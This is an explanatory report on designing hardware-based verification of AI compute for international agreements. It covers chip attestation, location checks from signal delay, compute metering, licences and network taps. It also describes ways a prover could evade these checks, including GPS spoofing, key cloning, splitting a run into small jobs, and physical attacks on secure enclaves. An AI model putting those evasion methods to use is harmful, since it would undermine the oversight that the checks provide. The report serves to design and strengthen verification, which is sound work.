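# Designing hardware-based verification of AI compute before a crisis

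## What it means to verify AI compute, and to prepare for it

Hardware-based verification of AI compute means using devices inside or around AI chips to check where the chips are and what their owners use them for. "Compute" is the processing work that specialised chips do to train and run AI models. The checks are meant to let parties who do not trust each other, such as rival governments, or a regulator and a company, rely on the same rules.

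An inspector standing beside a rack of AI chips can count them, copy their serial numbers and read the power meter, and still not know what the chips are computing. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for the public good takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. The same chips also run climate models. Satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a state's data centres and power supply, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge them of limited use for learning what goes on inside, so verification requires the owner's cooperation.

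The inspector also can't just ask for a login. The code, data and finished model are among the most valuable secrets a company or state has, and the owner could fake whatever appears on the screen. A useful check has to give an outsider good evidence while revealing very little else.

### The working vocabulary

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a chip built to do AI calculations efficiently, whereas an ordinary processor is built for many kinds of work. Shavit distinguishes accelerators from good gaming cards by their faster links between chips, which let hundreds or thousands of accelerators work together on one model.

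A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers that make up AI models. An H100 can do about 10^15 of them a second, so a thousand H100s running constantly would need about 116 days to do 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would take longer, because chips sit idle some of the time.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. For example, developers show a language model billions of sentences and adjust its weights after each batch. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, such as an answer to a question. A rule may well forbid one of these and allow the other on the same chips.

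The prover is the party whose compute is under inspection, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. When a regulator audits a cloud company, the company is the prover. Two states that inspect each other are each both prover and verifier, as the United States and Russia were with missiles under the START treaties. Shavit assumes a prover that might gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. If such a prover refuses to cooperate, that is itself grounds for suspicion, as it would be in a financial audit.

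An attestation is a signed statement from a device about itself. To find out whether a chip runs an approved version of some software, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, attaches the random number, signs the two together with a secret key locked inside it, and sends the result back. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how the verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the chip vendor's certificate, that the random number is the one just sent (otherwise the report could be an old one), and that the fingerprint matches the expected software. If a secret key leaks from the chip, or the manufacturer mishandles its own certification keys, the verifier can no longer tell a genuine report from a forgery.

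A commitment fixes a record without showing it. The prover puts the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and hands over only the string. A company might commit to its training log in March. If the verifier asks for the log in September and the company has changed a single digit, the strings will not match. (A log that was false in March will still match, so the verifier needs some other way to test its truth.)

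Commitments work well with spot checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier tests *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 tests give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the prover has a million records or a trillion.

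### From a rule to claims that someone can check

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer takes on extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined this threshold alongside American and British policy and found that regulators in all three places rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of testing them.

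A stricter, hypothetical rule would be a treaty that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Compliance would mean that no such run happened anywhere, which no instrument can measure. A verifier can instead account for the work the chips did and check whether any capacity is left over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on this kind of accounting. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them, using technology that keeps the contents confidential. The verifier then has four subgoals.

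| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How a prover could break the 10^25 rule here |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared uses happened as described | It reports a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as one of 8 × 10^24 |
| 1.B | The declared uses, if described truthfully, have the properties the rule requires | It reports a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP quite openly and hopes nobody does the sum |
| 2.A | The declared clusters had no other large-scale uses | It trains a second model on chips that it listed as idle |
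| 2.B | No large cluster is missing from the declarations | It trains in a data centre the verifier has never heard of |

The scheme's logic is that if every declared use is within the rule and no large use is undeclared, then every large use is within the rule.

Verification differs from one rule to another mainly in 1.B. For a cap on training compute, the verifier calculates the compute used from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a rule against models that can help build weapons, the verifier has to run evaluations on the model. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the remaining work is finding out which models, data and code the prover really used, which is the same whatever the rule. If so, engineers could build much of the equipment before anyone settles on a rule.

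*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that a government might want proved, such as that a set of chips does only inference, or that the model running on them has passed certain tests. Some tools can help prove several of these claims and others only one, and the firm asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

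A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. A prover set on cheating would build a hidden data centre, and the verifier would have only a 30 per cent chance of finding it. But Baker and colleagues note that a prover could also do half of a forbidden run on undeclared time in a known cluster and half in a hidden one, staying under the limit in each place. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold of the rule.

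Subgoal 2.B, finding hidden clusters, may well be the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect it to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They say satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A device fitted to a known cluster doesn't help find hidden ones. Cankaya and colleagues, whose method fingerprints the traffic in and out of a data centre, say that undeclared clusters are outside its scope.

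The four subgoals also apply only to large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They don't cover small models trained on a few dozen chips or, in most cases, stolen copies of large models running on ordinary hardware.

### Where the field began, and why it settled on chips

The usual starting point is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. The main problem it addressed was that companies were publishing ethical principles to which nobody could hold them. It proposed that they make "verifiable claims", statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can gather evidence. One chapter covered hardware, and an appendix covered arms control. The hardware chapter made modest requests. It called for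 industry and academia to develop security features for accelerators, since protected enclaves then existed only on general-purpose chips, and for at least one laboratory to work out in detail how much compute a single project had used.

Shavit's 2023 proposal was designed for a harder opponent, a state with its own hackers. It combined checks at three points: chips that occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, data centres that keep the training records needed to explain those weights, and tracking of chips from the factory onward. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year, out of an assumed world stock of 10 million, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days. If inspectors checked 1,000 chips each a year, this would take about 232 of them, fewer than the 280 that the International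 Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The stock of chips is now larger than that assumption allowed. Koopmanschap and Barten use the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Because the sample has to grow almost in proportion to the stock, the same calculation now gives about 470 inspectors, which is still a small agency. The harder problem, which Shavit acknowledged at the time, is that many chips already sold lack the security features the plan needs, and governments may not be able to find them, let alone refit them.

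*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for focusing on chips that most later work repeats. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. People can easily copy and share data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. A cluster big enough for frontier training is detectable because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. The work chips do can also be measured in countable units. Finally, the supply chain depends on very few firms: ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use.

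The claim that compute can be counted is the least secure. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, but Brundage and colleagues had found no standard way to measure it, partly because chips now mix number formats, and an operation on 8-bit numbers is much less demanding on the hardware than one on 64-bit numbers. Ansari found that existing policy lacks verification. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their own approach is limited because better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and some dangerous models never needed much.

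### Designing, installing and agreeing

Preparing for verification can mean three jobs. Designing a mechanism means working out how it should work, building a prototype and having capable people try to break it. Installing it means putting it in or on the chips that matter. Agreeing to use it means that the parties accept a rule, an institution to judge breaches of the rule, and the mechanism's readings as evidence. Each job needs the consent of different people, and a party can do one without the others.

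Design is the stage that requires the least agreement. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo is already building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, even though there is no treaty for it to serve. Staff of the leading AI companies asked for more of this work in an open letter in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had 1,224 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories could ask for the means to slow down without agreeing on when to slow down, or whether to.

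Verification mechanisms can also be installed before there is an agreement to verify, sometimes by accident. Every H100 already contains counters that track operations, memory use and power. But they are meant for debugging, and software on the machine can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering compute against a determined cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that governments introduce checks to enforce export controls, learn from running them, and perhaps later use the same checks for an international agreement on AI.

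A promise can also come before the device it depends on. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with approval to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips, said it intended to develop and implement a framework for securing them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes a US official who described it as a voluntary pilot using cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. The European threshold is similar, except that developers are legally bound by a number that no outsider can yet confirm.

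The jobs take different lengths of time, and for some mechanisms installation takes the longest. Ansari cites an estimate that compute meters built into chips would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips in use had them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Devices that fit onto existing machines could avoid some of this wait. There is disagreement about how much of this work to do before governments have agreed on anything, and some positions combine acting now with waiting. Winter and Bullock (2026), for example, argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build up their capacity at once and avoid overregulating in the short term.

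## Checks built into AI chips

Data-centre AI chips already contain secret keys, activity counters and security circuits, and a software update could adapt some of these for verification. Other proposed checks would need new circuits. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip function that reports on or limits how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises an August 2024 workshop on these mechanisms. It notes that all of them may face attacks from the chip's own user, whereas chip security normally protects the user from outsiders.

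### Location from signal delay

A chip's own GPS reading is poor evidence of its location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that researchers have faked GPS signals for about $200 and that real signals may not reach inside a data centre. The report recommends estimating location by timing messages instead.

The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a random number, as in any attestation, and measures how long the chip takes to sign it with its secret key and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km a millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be inside a circle with a radius of 1,000 km around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles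 overlap.

The owner can delay the reply or send it by a roundabout route, but a longer round trip only makes the chip look farther away and widens the circle it could be in. It can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be inside a small circle around Osaka. IAPS suggests a hard time limit because, if the reply comes late, the verifier can't rule out that the chip is somewhere forbidden.

The report works through an example with real network timings. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is within a 933 km circle around Osaka, which excludes China. If the company then resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the circle's radius grows to 4,848 km, enough to include Japan and most of China. The regulator learns only that the owner can no longer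 show that the chip is in Japan, which is a reason to investigate.

Honest owners can fail this test too, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A 356-millisecond round trip shows only that a chip is within 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two points are much more than 20,000 km apart. The verifier therefore needs landmarks that are close to the chips and well connected to them.

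Estimating the likely distance from typical internet delays could give a verifier a more precise answer, but it gives up the physical guarantee. An owner with a private fibre line avoids the usual congestion and detours, so the chip looks closer than it is. IAPS estimates that renting such a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, costs $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even the speed of fibre isn't an absolute limit, since radio and laser links through air or space are faster. The absolute limit is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. Using that figure expands the circle around Osaka for the honest Tokyo chip from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just far enough to reach Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real timings, the report predicts that this stricter test would often fail to clear honest chips, perhaps more than half the time.

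*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether a GPU's round-trip times could rule out 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The times ruled out nine and were consistent with the true location. One of the 169 measuring stations that replied gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. A single bad station is easy to discard, but stations controlled by an adversary are a more serious problem. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the stations shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

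This method locates whichever device signed the reply. If the owner can copy the secret key into a second device, that device can stay in Tokyo and answer the landmarks while the real chip works in Shanghai. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with the chip and specialised laboratory tools might be able to extract the key. They tried instead to identify each chip by its small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the parts of a chip race one another, in a pattern set by a number from the verifier, and records the order in which they finish. Among 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

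But each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program a third of one per cent faster would gain about 10 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 1,000 km. Tee and Happel say they have not yet shown that nobody can speed up the program or imitate the chip, so for now location verification depends on the key.

The basic method is nearly ready to use. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a rudimentary version already works on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. The paper estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The 2024 report's estimate was much lower, at under $1 million for several years. The paper also notes that a chip can't respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method would miss a diversion in transit until someone plugged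 the chip in. A data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security poses a similar problem.

A chip's location also doesn't show what it is being used for. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who presents this as an advantage because the customer's work stays private. FlexHEG, a proposed secure add-on for AI chips, would protect privacy further by letting the device report only that it is in a permitted area. But someone verifying a cap on training could not tell from location alone whether a chip in a permitted building was doing a forbidden run.

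### What chips can already attest

To learn about use, the verifier needs to know what software the chip is running, and current chips can supply part of the answer. In Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's own account, each GPU has an identity key fused into it and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.)

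Confidential computing builds on this to create a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the machine where programs run on data that the machine's operator can't read. Nvidia sells it mainly for privacy. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records on a rented machine without showing them to the cloud company.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU first starts in its confidential mode. The CPU produces a signed report on the software loaded at launch, and the GPU produces another on itself. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass verification. The verifier receives a file of signed claims. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* uses the same procedure and claims for Hopper and Blackwell, so one program could check both.

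In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne says such claims can establish today that a device is a genuine Nvidia chip, that it has the latest security updates, and what code is running in the sealed environment. A developer might use this to show that an agreed safety test ran on a model and gave a certain score, without handing over the weights. Aarne says that much of the technology exists only as a patchwork without common standards, and that governments can't make agreements about it until precise standards define what they are agreeing to.

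The number of chips a sealed environment can cover is growing quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 left the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, and that the next generation added encryption for both. Ansari's statement in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support work spread over several of them was therefore already out of date. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia also lists attestation among the functions of that system's network cards. Frontier training still uses many racks, so a verifier would have to combine their reports.

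Some gaps would remain even with larger sealed environments. The reports describe the software at launch, so the verifier has to understand what that software can do afterwards. Confidential mode is also optional, so attestation is poor at showing that a company did no undeclared work, though it confirms declared work well. A company could attest to a harmless job on Monday and run something else in ordinary mode on Tuesday without making Monday's report false.

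The verifier also has to trust Nvidia's design. Only one component of the confidential computing system is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments, with informed guesses for the parts the experiments couldn't reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and says that location checks could need new chips for that reason. If that protection failed, an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw.

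### When the prover owns the machine

The most serious weakness is that people with physical access to the hardware can attack it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a rival chipmaker's version of confidential computing, cites three papers that report such attacks on trusted execution environments. The papers are from the 2025 and 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference. One team calls its attack practical, and another calls its own low-cost. An attack on the CPU matters for AI chips too, because the verifier's trust in the whole arrangement is anchored in the CPU, as *C8s* (2026) explains.

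The guarantees of confidential computing mostly exclude such attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of AI models with an Intel processor and an H100, explicitly excludes both them and GPU swaps. This is reasonable for a bank renting machines from a large cloud company, which would lose its customers if caught tampering. But a prover under a treaty keeps the machines in its own locked facilities for years and may have help from a state laboratory. A valid signature therefore gives the verifier good evidence that no remote hacker has interfered, but much weaker evidence that the owner hasn't.

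Ansari thinks this is manageable. Companies dodging a rule would mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can counter many of those attacks. States can take a chip apart in a laboratory, but doing so to thousands of chips is implausible even for them. A worse threat from a state is a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, which would spread to every chip made. On this view, the hardware should show signs of tampering when inspectors look, but it need not be impossible to break.

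Whether the argument works depends on how many chips a cheat has to break and how much it costs to break each one. Cheap attacks weaken it, and so does a verifier that accepts a report from any genuine chip, because one stolen key can then sign any number of false reports. If the verifier instead keeps a register and expects each chip to answer with its own key, a cheat who wants to hide a thousand chips needs a thousand keys. Aarne would add tamper-evident cameras and controls on who enters the building, both open to outside checks.

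### Counting the work

To enforce a cap on training compute, a verifier needs to know the total compute used. On-chip metering would provide that total, which location checks and attestation do not. In the process O’Gara and colleagues describe, a circuit counts some sign of activity, a protected part of the chip signs the count, and the verifier checks the signature and adds up the counts from all the chips. Suppose the meters on a thousand H100s record a total of 10^25 FLOP over some months, and the company's declared runs account for 8 × 10^24. The verifier can then ask about the remaining 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

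The designer has to choose what to count. Floating-point operations are the obvious choice, but chips can also multiply matrices quickly with whole numbers, and a prover could evade a meter that ignored those circuits by using them. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security whose design the workshop report discusses, prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and hard to falsify. But the clock keeps ticking while a chip waits for data. If a chip worked at 40 per cent of its full speed, a verifier who assumed full speed would conclude that it had done two and a half times its real work. Clock cycles are therefore better for setting an upper limit than for measuring a particular run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting several things at once, so that a verifier can detect tampering with one count by comparing it with the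 others.

The counters already in the H100 are the cheapest starting point but the easiest to cheat. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few for a block that must also resist attacks that read its power use or disturb its voltage. flexHEG instead puts a single guarding processor in a sealed enclosure. When Ansari reviewed these two new designs, nobody had built either one or tested it against physical attack.

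Even a perfect meter would record how much work each chip did, but not which model the work was for. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. To detect this, the verifier needs to know which chips worked together. O’Gara and colleagues consider two ways to limit which chips can do so. The manufacturer could lock a fixed group of chips together and allow only slow connections to the outside, or each chip could check the identity of the others and connect to no more than a set number. In either case, a few compromised devices could connect the groups. The limits would also matter less as developers learn to train over slow connections, and Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

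Telling training from inference is a separate problem. According to Ansari, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the users of those clusters weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody had systematically tested the software on disguised work.

### Licences that run out

An authority can license a chip in advance to do a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down. The authority writes the chip's identity number, a licence number and the allowance into a small file and signs it. The chip checks the signature against a key in memory that the owner can't alter. A meter then subtracts the chip's work from the allowance. In one proposal from RAND, a research organisation, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells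 processors with a similar mechanism, in which customers buy a licence to unlock features.

The details in the licence file prevent particular kinds of cheating. An owner can't forge a licence without the authority's secret key, or use one chip's licence on another chip. Licence numbers only go up, so the chip rejects an old one. This works only if the chip keeps the last number while it is switched off, which requires secure permanent memory. According to O'Gara and colleagues, an owner could still make the meter undercount or bypass the mechanism that slows the chip.

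Licences can limit compute without any report back to the authority. If each licence allows 10^22 FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs a thousand of them, so an authority that gives a company only 900 knows those licences can't cover it. This would suit data centres cut off from the internet, where staff could carry the licence files in by hand. Small licences give the authority closer control but need frequent renewal, and a late renewal could leave an expensive data centre idle.

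Unlike the other three functions, a licence enforces a rule as well as providing evidence about it. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore shut down another country's chips by not signing, and Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one government to have that power. Several researchers have proposed that a licence should need the consent of multiple governments, but no one has worked out in detail who would sign, or what would happen if one of them didn't answer.

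### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari places these functions in a wider taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some appear in more than one grade because a simple version is ready long before one that could withstand a hostile state.

| Readiness | What the grade means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls, legal duties to report training |
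| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location from signal delay, chip registers, attestation built on commercial confidential computing |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, attestation secure against states, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training that starts only when several parties approve it cryptographically |

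The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between many states would most need, including metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are still in research. Most of those that are ready now monitor activity or rely on administrative steps, such as a cloud company closing an account. The important exception is physical inspection, which is ready now and which Ansari counts among the core tools for a treaty. But inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't watch a data centre continuously.

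The grades are one researcher's judgement from published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They can also go out of date, as the remark about multiple GPUs did. Newer chips remove one reason for the low grade given to attestation of AI workloads, but physical attacks are still a reason to keep it low. There has been no comparable progress on metering. Ansari advises lawmakers to fund the missing research rather than pass rules that assume the results already exist.

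## Checks added to existing data centres

Nobody can build a new meter into a chip that is already sitting in a rack, but engineers can put equipment around it. Prompts, answers, training data and finished models all travel over cables. A device on a cable can record what passes, whether or not the verifier trusts the chip at the other end. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives examples of what such records could prove, such as that a data centre runs only approved models and hosts no unreported training. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI.)

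*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, sets out a complete system of this kind, which has not yet been built. MIRI published it as a working paper in June 2026, partly to attract corrections. The design assumes two rival states, each colluding with its own companies. It also assumes that the prover wants to break the rules without getting caught, and that the verifier would steal the prover's model weights and customer data if the equipment made that possible.

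### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a letter. The request reaches a group of a few hundred chips over an optical cable, and the letter goes back the same way. A network tap on that cable receives a copy of everything that passes. The tap can't identify where the letter begins or ends, since the cable also carries file transfers, administrators' commands and other people's requests. It cuts the traffic into batches, computes a hash of each and sends the hashes to the verifier as commitments. The verifier receives nothing else at this stage.

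The tap's outgoing fibre splits in two, so the prover receives the same hashes as the verifier. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap is sending nothing else. The tap doesn't add time stamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each party records when the hashes arrive. The prover then stores the traffic, or whatever is needed to reproduce it, and keeps a manifest of what the hashes stand for. For example, the manifest might identify one run of hashes as the answer to a particular request and the next run as a file download.

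Most requests are not checked any further. But the verifier can pick any of the stored hashes at random, even months later, and demand the traffic behind them. The prover feeds that traffic into a sealed auditing room inside its own building, so the confidential data never leaves the site. Computers in the room check that the traffic matches the hashes, reconstruct the request and run the model on it again. If the output is the same, they screen the job against the agreed rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an approved list. They release only a verdict, in a format that both parties accepted beforehand. For a clean record, the verdict may be just a list of the hashes checked.

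If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the check. A different letter could mean either that the prover lied about the job or that a machine malfunctioned. If the computers in the room disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate. A dishonest computer could also fail on purpose, and each such failure would pass one bit of information to the verifier, so the parties must agree on how many faults to tolerate.

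Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question. The checks won't deter anyone if a cheat can always blame a glitch, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every glitch as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, and wants both parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it.

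### Who has to trust what

In this design, each party relies on some equipment of its own, and the other party checks the output. This avoids the need for a digital device that both parties must trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such devices and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

| Part of the system | Who relies on it | What protects the other party |
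|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The verifier, for a true fingerprint of the traffic | The prover gets a copy of the tap's whole output and recomputes the hashes |
| Relay that strips hidden signals from outgoing messages | The prover, to prevent leaks | The verifier gets a copy of what the relay passed on and compares it with the original |
| Stored traffic and manifest | The prover, which keeps them | An altered record no longer matches its hash |
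| Replay computers | Each party relies on its own | No verdict leaves the room unless the computers agree |
| Fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both can inspect them, since they contain no digital logic |

A fibre splitter can be as simple as two glass strands fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The replay computers are much harder to secure because they have to run whole AI models. Cankaya recommends at least three, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with different suppliers and software so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

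Each of these computers consists of two machines. A fast one, which may be an ordinary AI accelerator, does the heavy calculation, and a small, simple one compares the result with the prover's claim. The fast machine never receives the claimed answer, so even if someone has tampered with it, it can't copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

Both parties also need good physical security. A prover could try to bypass the taps by sending data out as radio signals or through the power lines. Countermeasures include filters, enclosures, sensors and jamming. Cankaya considers it far more practical to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak.

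Leaking even a few bits from the auditing room could matter, because the verifier's computer handles the prover's secrets there. A valuable idea for an algorithm or a sensitive line in a customer's prompt can be quite short. But the room might hold only three racks, so the prover can guard it far more strictly than the rest of the building.

### How much the verifier has to replay

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier relies on spot checks and needs to find only one false record to expose a cheat.

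Suppose the verifier replays a random fraction *s* of all records. It misses each false record with probability 1 − *s* and misses all *n* false records with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, so it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If the verifier replays one record in a thousand and the prover has falsified 5,000, this probability is about 99.3 per cent. With 1,000 false records it is about 63 per cent, and with 100 it is less than 10 per cent.

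Cankaya starts from the number of tests instead, which suits a verifier who wants to limit the share of false records. Counting false records shows how much a cheat could get away with, though the harm depends on how much work each record can hide. A thousand false records would be disastrous if each covered a day of work on a whole cluster, but trivial next to a frontier training run if each covered one chatbot answer. The scheme therefore needs to limit the computing behind each record.

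The replay also has to give exactly the same result, which is hard to achieve because AI chips round their numbers. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips that add in a different order can produce slightly different answers from the same model. A verifier who accepts near matches leaves the prover some room to hide information in the differences.

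Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference programs give repeatable results without slower settings if the prover avoids certain operations and records the right details. Most of these details, such as the chip model and software version, stay fixed. Only the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, keeps changing. Cankaya also reproduced the rounding of several kinds of Nvidia GPU in software, so the verifier doesn't need identical chips. This software is a proof of concept and hasn't been tuned for speed.

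### Taps at the edge and taps inside

The cost of the taps depends mainly on which cables they are installed on. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, and taps on its internal links roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the external links and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones.

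Checks at the edge of the data centre are cheap because only a few cables leave the building, and they carry mostly text and files. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The operator of the German exchange, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But the low estimate assumes total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the traffic from users' requests, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

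Inside the building, the chips exchange intermediate results very quickly, and even a small delay would slow them down. Cankaya would use glass splitters, which add almost no delay, to record random samples of the traffic. But a splitter diverts some of the light from the cable, and it isn't yet clear that enough would remain for the newest links. Short connections within a rack often use copper, which can't be split this way.

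In principle, taps at the edge are enough, because the owner's instructions and results have to cross it. The inside taps are a backup in case someone finds a way to smuggle a little information past the edge taps, and they can also record the exchanges between chips that large training runs depend on. For a cluster that does only inference, Cankaya would instead draw the boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic never crosses a tap.

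### Training or inference?

Replay shows that a recorded job produced its recorded output, but not whether the job was training. A verifier could read the code to check, but the code may contain the prover's trade secrets, or the prover may have disguised what it does. Mathematicians have also proved that no program can correctly classify every possible piece of code.

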